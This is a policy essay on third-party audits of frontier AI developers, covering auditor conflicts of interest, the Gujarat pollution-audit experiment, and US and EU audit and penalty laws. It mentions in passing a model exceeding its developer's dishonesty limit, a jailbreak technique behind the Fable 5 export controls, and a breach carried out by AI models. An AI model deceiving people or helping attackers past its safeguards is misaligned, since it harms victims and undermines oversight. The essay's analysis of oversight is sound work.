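In nearly every audit market, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. An auditor who reports that 25 of a company's 40 clauses can't be tested may therefore not be rehired.

Suppose a thorough misuse audit costs $1 million. A second firm charges $500,000 because it accepts a narrower scope and reruns fewer tests. Both audits end in a signed report, so the developer has good reason to prefer the cheaper one, especially if that firm's earlier clients all received favourable opinions. The thorough firm must lower its standards or lose the work. It can lower them without falsifying anything, by agreeing to leave out a model, accepting a doubtful explanation, or moving a serious finding from the summary to an appendix.

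Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor next year, which gives the current one a reason to be lenient. The risk to an auditor's reputation may not be enough to deter it. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes how Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. By then, investors had already lost their money.

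### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on remedies comes from a two-year randomised experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a certified auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these safeguards, auditors were probably skipping measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit when the proper work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

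The researchers and the state's pollution regulator took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
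- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. Their skill and character were the same in both, so the incentives must explain most of the improvement.

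Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was just above the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed what plants did only where a severe penalty was likely.

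Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had no separate comparison group for it. The new system also did not noticeably reduce missing audits. Each year, roughly 30 per cent of the plants filed no report, with no significant difference between the two groups.

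### What carries over to AI

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, and central payment is again the remedy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that hires auditors at a set rate. Random assignment is harder for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but only a handful of companies build frontier models and few teams can audit them. An AI auditor also needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. For example, a developer might have the same auditor for three years, with neither side able to end the contract early.

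Back-checks would need some redesign because there are so few developers. An inspector who re-examined one whole audit in five would miss a dishonest one 80 per cent of the time. Repeating a random fifth of the tests in every audit would be better. An auditor who had falsified ten results would then escape detection about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The developer would have to preserve the exact model and filter settings, because otherwise a different result might only mean that the system had changed.

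A bigger difference is that pollution has units and a legal limit. Two competent engineers at the same pipe should get similar readings, and two teams can compare refusal rates on the same 1,000 requests. But a second team can't back-check a judgement that the remaining risk is "acceptable". An accuracy bonus might encourage auditors to concentrate on the measurements that are easiest to repeat. Few authorities have power over a developer comparable to that of Gujarat's regulator, which could cut off a factory's electricity. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

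### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, under which employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor compares the tool's results for people of different sexes and racial groups.

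Few audits have appeared. In the law's first year, a team led from Cornell University checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits on 18 of them. A later search for every public audit up to early November 2024 found 116. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many employers use a tool that the law covers. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test.

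The state comptroller called the city's enforcement over the law's first two years "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's own department had found one. The department also had trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's statement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

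The law's main design fault was that the regulator looked for violations in information that the violators were supposed to publish, and had no list of the companies that had to be audited. The law also sets no pass mark and doesn't make an employer stop using a tool that performs badly. An employer with an embarrassing result could therefore expect more trouble from publishing it than from staying silent. Illinois avoids the main fault by making large developers register with the state a year before their audits begin.

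### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act also makes clear which companies must be audited. The European Commission names the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and these must be audited every year. Under Article 37, the auditor gets access to data and premises and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The Commission receives the reports, and the public gets versions without the confidential parts.

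But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. The Act bars fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one company, and forbids related consulting for a year before and after the audit. An auditor can still hold other large contracts with the same company. In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, Google and Meta both used EY, which also audits their financial accounts. EY may have done the work well, but a dispute with either company could also put that financial audit work at risk.

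The criteria were also a problem. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society but sets no figures, and auditors in the first round had to rely heavily on the platforms' own definitions and benchmarks. No public body licenses these auditors specifically for this work or can bar them from it for doing it badly. AI audits would have the same weaknesses if a law required only an annual report from an independent auditor.

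### Inspecting and accrediting auditors

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect financial auditors. The board is a private non-profit under government supervision. It decides which firms may audit listed companies, examines some of their audits, and can fine or bar firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

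For a misuse audit, an inspector might read the auditor's working papers, check whether the evidence supports the opinion and have another team repeat some of the attacks. That would discourage careless work, but it wouldn't stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, because even under the accounting board, companies hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks, or repeat checks of auditors' work, are a weak incentive on their own because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. When Congress created the board, three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

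Accreditors assess auditors before they start work. Brundage and colleagues want tiers of certification and endorsements for specialities, so that a firm might qualify to test cyber safeguards but not biological ones. This would help clients who can't judge technical skill themselves, but it is weaker evidence that a skilled auditor will report bad news.

### California's SB 813 and regulatory markets

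California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, into law on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The two laws set up a system for approving auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. Readers could wrongly infer such a requirement from the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

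The Act (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency will also write procedures for suspending or removing an organization for problems such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. The assessed company may pay the verifier at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result.

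AB 1405 covers AI auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before auditing the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law stops them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the company immediately afterwards, unless a broader conflict-of-interest rule applies.

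According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version of the bill would have let the attorney general designate private regulators for three years at a time. If someone sued over an injury involving a model that one of these regulators had certified, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient regulator. In the final Act, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

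The first version resembled regulatory markets, a proposal developed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients caused too much harm.

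Judging regulators by outcomes could work for fraud, where the government can count victims, but it is much less convincing for catastrophes. Suppose a careless regulator supervises ten developers, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of no disaster in the first year is about 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰), and if none happens, the regulator looks as good as a careful one. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulator's methods as well, which requires much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

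The California laws have divided the industry. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). BABL AI, an audit firm, testified for an early version of AB 1405. It has a commercial interest, since registration could keep out cheaper and less qualified competitors. The agency estimated that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

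Other governments are considering licences. Virginia has ordered a study of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) summarises a federal discussion draft from June 2026 that would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would judge whether the developer had followed its framework, which is all the Illinois audit covers, and also whether the framework was adequate.

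### An industry body, insurers and outside researchers

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement, in which a US-led standards body would test frontier models. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September.

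If every developer had to use the same tester, none could shop for a lenient one. But the companies paying for that tester could also shape its tests. The stockbrokers' authority answers to a government regulator, and an AI version without one would be much weaker. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty for developers to fix the faults testers find. Elon Musk suggested that rival developers test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them and would learn each other's secrets.

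Insurers could hire auditors to help decide whether to cover a developer and at what price. Unlike the developer, an insurer loses money if the auditor overlooks a danger. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover. But an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $50 billion one, so it has little financial reason to look for the worst cases.

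Legal protection for outside researchers costs little and avoids the payment problem, because the company doesn't hire them. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided that researchers and auditors follow established practices. Such protection doesn't give researchers access to the company's private records, so it can supplement an audit but not replace one.

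### Who pays, who sets the criteria and who can remove an auditor

The table's last column concerns losing the right to practise. Under most of these arrangements, an auditor can also lose the client, because the audited company can choose a different auditor next time.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the audit | Who sets the criteria | Who can bar the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Central pool | The state, through pollution limits | The regulator |
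| New York City hiring law | Employer or software supplier | The city, without a pass mark | No licensing body |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | The Act, with details from auditors and platforms | No dedicated licensing body |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | The Act and the developer's own framework | No licensing body |
| Overseer modelled on US accounting | Probably the developer | The overseer, with government approval | The overseer |
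| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Usually the assessed company | State law; verifiers propose methods | Government Operations Agency |
| Regulatory markets | Developer | Government sets outcomes, private regulators set methods | Government |
| Hassabis's standards body | Probably member companies | The body | Undecided |
| Accreditation | Usually the developer | The accrediting body, for auditors' skills | The accrediting body |
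| Insurers | Insurer, which recovers the cost from premiums | Insurer | Insurer, for its own policies only |
| Protected outside researchers | Universities, charities or public grants | The researchers | Nobody, but they can lose the protection |

Gujarat's experimental version is the only one of the four existing audit mandates in the table under which the audited company neither chose nor paid its auditor. An insurer's auditor or a protected researcher wouldn't depend on the developer for work or fees either. Most of the American proposals would improve the list of auditors but still let the company choose from it. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026, which the Assembly committee quotes, comes closer to the Gujarat model than most. It suggests using government money or a pooled fund so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on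 alternative ways to pay auditors, along with standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

### The market in late 2026

The White House accord gives its six signatories until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, well before California has approved any auditors. They can choose from several kinds of organisation. Research non-profits such as METR and SecureBio know how models behave. Security companies such as Irregular specialise in attacks, and certification firms such as Schellman specialise in management systems. Consultancies, including Accenture and Booz Allen, sell evaluations alongside other services. Few of these organisations can do all the work a misuse audit needs, so a consortium may be the best choice.

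Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of work and has certified Anthropic's AI management system, so she has an interest in stricter rules that favour accredited firms. Her example is still a good test for a contract. A firm that helped design a developer's controls shouldn't then give an opinion on them. She also praises a joint product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI insurance and certification company, which combines an ordinary examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

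Brundage and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome. The co-authors include staff of METR, Transluce, SaferAI, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work or influence if audits became normal. Their proposals may still be right, but somebody other than prospective auditors should decide how much auditing the law requires.

METR has received the most scrutiny. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out some of its staff for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a serious danger. Others object to METR's links with developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently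 moved to METR. METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

METR does accept free use of AI companies' models. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a California Senate news item on the site of SB 813's author. The investigators used a model from the same family as the ones that carried out the attack. Free credits are better than a fee that METR could keep, but an investigator who can't afford to work without them still depends on the company's goodwill. A pooled fund could pay for the credits instead.

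The two criticisms of METR concern opposite biases. Someone who believes that AI is extremely dangerous might exaggerate a risk, while someone with friends or future employers at a developer might play it down. Neither suspicion shows that a particular finding is wrong. A client can address both by asking auditors to disclose all such ties and having a second team with a different background repeat the most important tests. Banning everyone with a connection would have much greater drawbacks, because developers have trained many of the people who understand these models. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit.

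AI auditing lacks experience more than people. If a thorough audit took ten people six months, auditing the six signatories once a year would need 30 full-time specialists. That is a small number, but developers compete for the same people and can usually pay more. According to the Assembly committee, business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405. They had an interest in delaying regulation, but they were right that auditors lacked agreed procedures and professional rules. Auditors are unlikely to develop either without regular work, which is a reason to start with modest audits rather than wait for the profession to mature.

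The White House doesn't intend to choose the auditors. An official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and need to agree among themselves on what they want. So for now, a developer has to make its own auditor harder to influence. The board committee that the accord requires could choose the firm instead of leaving that to the managers whose work is under review. It could commit to three years of fees in advance, so that the auditor wouldn't lose money by giving an unfavorable report in the first year. It could also pay a second firm to repeat a random fifth of the tests, and publish both contracts with only the prices and security details removed.

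## What happens when a developer breaks its own rules

An auditor who finds that a developer released a model before finishing its safeguard tests can report the breach but can't punish the developer. In California, New York and Illinois, the state's attorney general would have to sue the company. In the European Union, the European Commission would have to act.

### Who can fine a developer

| Law | Who can act | What they must show | Maximum fine | In force |
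|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The provider broke its duties, or refused information or access, intentionally or through negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | A missing or inadequate document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
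| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | As in California | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Attorney general | As in California, or a missing audit | As in New York | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the fine depends on how severe the violation is. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone suffered harm or that the company broke its framework on purpose. The penalty clauses in all three states cover only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

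None of the three penalty clauses gives the attorney general power to stop a release. New York forbids large developers to operate a frontier model there without registering, but New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets the fine at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the fees owed. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* sets the same daily fine.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. Breaking the Code of Practice is not an offence in itself, but the Commission takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

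### No known fines

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a case against a developer or fined one under any of these laws, and no court appears to have ruled on what a safety framework means. The laws in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. California has come closest to a case with the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which its attorney general would neither confirm nor deny investigating. The attorney general or the Commission could be investigating in private, so the lack of fines doesn't show that developers have complied.

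### Why vague clauses are hard to enforce

To win a case against a developer for violating its own framework, an attorney general has to show what the clause required and that the developer did something else. The attorney general can rarely show either when the clause promises safeguards "as appropriate". A precise clause makes the case much easier. When xAI exceeded its 50 per cent limit on dishonesty, for example, the limit and the score were both public, but this happened in August 2025, before California's law took effect.

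Vague wording also helps a company defend itself against a charge of making false statements. If a company says it followed its framework, and a generous but arguable reading of the framework supports that claim, it can use SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, even if a court later prefers a stricter reading. The exemption doesn't cover breaking the framework, so the state can fine a company that fails to stay within a precise limit despite its best efforts.

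Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and a judge may hesitate to fine a company under a rule whose meaning was uncertain at the time. The legislature asked for SB 53 to be "liberally construed", which would help the attorney general, but that instruction may not extend to a company's own framework.

The attorney general could instead argue that a very vague framework does not meet the law's content requirements. That would be difficult in California, whose law prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's wording is somewhat stronger because it requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, and a promise of appropriate safeguards is arguably not detailed.

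### What a $1 million fine deters

California's maximum fine is $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million cutoff for a large developer. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005 per cent, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum for the larger company would be $600 million, or 3 per cent.

Suppose that company can release a model now or spend two more weeks testing the safeguards, and the delay would cost $10 million. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that California will discover the early release and win in court, the expected fine is at most $200,000. The maximum fine would have to exceed $50 million for the delay to be cheaper. Under the EU's maximum, a chance of less than 2 per cent would be enough to make the delay cheaper.

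This calculation treats the early release as one violation, but SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a violation. If a developer broke three clauses of its framework at each of eight releases, an attorney general might count 24 violations. The maximum penalty would then be $24 million in California and $70 million each in New York and Illinois, where the maximum rises to $3 million for each violation after the first. The total of $164 million is 0.8 per cent of $20 billion, and a judge might count far fewer violations.

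A fine could also lead to larger losses. Customers may leave, and an official finding would help anyone who sues over the same conduct. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for stock-market listings by July 2026. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if it misled them, so exaggerating how well a safeguard works could cost a company far more than $1 million. These losses are hard to estimate in advance, and most would occur only if the breach became public.

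### Employees who report a breach

Employees may know what a vague clause meant inside the company and whether anyone followed it. California forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

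An employee who is dismissed after making a report can sue. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns that a big customer has a version without filters would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, although outside staff may do some of the testing. The clause doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may inform. Illinois has similar rules, while New York's Act has no section on whistleblowers.

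Outsiders will learn little about individual reports because California exempts them from its public-records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports without names, which could at least show whether anyone is using the reporting system.

### Private lawsuits and contracts

Private citizens can't sue to enforce the New York or Illinois laws, and only the attorney general can seek fines under California's. But all three laws leave existing legal rights in place, so a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach has to rest on general law, such as negligence. The claimant would have to show that OpenAI was careless and that this caused the damage. The framework could still serve as evidence, because a company that skipped a precaution it had promised will find it harder to argue that the precaution was unnecessary.

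Most victims of misuse would have a harder time than Hugging Face, because they rarely know which model was involved. Even if they do, the developer can blame the person who misused it, and New York's Act expressly preserves that defence.

A business customer can write the developer's promises into its contract. The contract might require the developer to give notice before weakening a filter and to share each audit report, and it might let the customer leave without penalty after a breach. The customer can then act without a regulator. A small buyer may have to accept the developer's standard terms, but a government department or large bank can negotiate.

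Governments can also use their purchasing power against a developer's safeguards. Thomas and colleagues report that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The designation prevents contractors from using Anthropic's AI in military work, so the company lost business for keeping its restrictions. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a checker should ask whether a developer has agreed to contract terms that conflict with it.

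### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has taken much stronger action over possible misuse without alleging that a developer broke its framework. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against its use for hacking. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The order barred access by foreign nationals, even those in the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

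The government said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic believed that a jailbreak had prompted the order. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

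Sources gave conflicting accounts of what happened before the order. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it.

The controls lasted 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a letter of 26 June let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had added a safeguard to block the technique. It had also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments, a much stronger sanction than any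 in state law. But the commitments as reported, such as a promise to work "diligently" with the government, are about as hard to audit as a vague framework.

It is uncertain whether the order was lawful. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies. An expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used the law this way. Other specialists pointed out that export rules don't control remote access, which is how most people use AI models. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official later told Congress the order had no interagency review and needed none. Anthropic complied, and the controls apparently ended without a court ruling.

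Opinions on the danger also differed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued for taking the risk seriously. Anthropic had considered the version without safeguards too dangerous for public release, so the public version might be dangerous too if people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

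A suspension can cost far more than a state fine. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue lost 5 per cent of its sales for 18 days, it would lose about $49 million, or 49 times California's maximum fine. But a company can't avoid this kind of order by keeping its promises, since the government doesn't need to show that the company broke any. The order therefore gave developers a reason to stay on good terms with the administration and to strengthen their safeguards, but little reason to follow their own frameworks.

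### Larger fines and smaller promises

Legislators originally wanted larger fines. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million. New York cut its limits, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have set higher fines for developers whose models caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for repeat offences. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, that would have been $100 million and then $300 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a company to stop.

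The arithmetic supports larger fines, ideally set as a share of revenue so that they grow with the company. The objection is that they would give companies an even stronger reason to write and promise less, because a developer that risks a $600 million fine for missing its own deadline will probably stop setting deadlines.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already put thinner commitments in the frameworks they wrote for legal purposes than in their voluntary ones. This supports the objection, but it also suggests that keeping fines low doesn't prevent the problem. Writing less isn't always legally safer, either. Cooley advises developers to keep consistent records of their evaluations, risk assessments and incident responses because they will need them in an audit.

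Industry groups add that heavy penalties would be unfair while the standards are unsettled. The Daily Herald reported that a representative of TechNet, a trade association, objected that the Illinois bill would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That complaint is reasonable when it concerns an auditor's opinion on whether a risk is acceptable, but much weaker when a company hides a failed test or doesn't hire an auditor.

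Legislators could therefore set different maximum fines for different violations. They could reserve fines based on revenue for false statements, hidden incidents and missing audits, because a company can't escape liability for these by promising less. A developer that missed its own numerical target and promptly reported the miss would pay little or nothing. The law would also need to require a minimum level of precision in developers' commitments, or they would still have a reason to avoid numerical targets. New York's new office might set that minimum by rule, but only the legislature can raise the fines.
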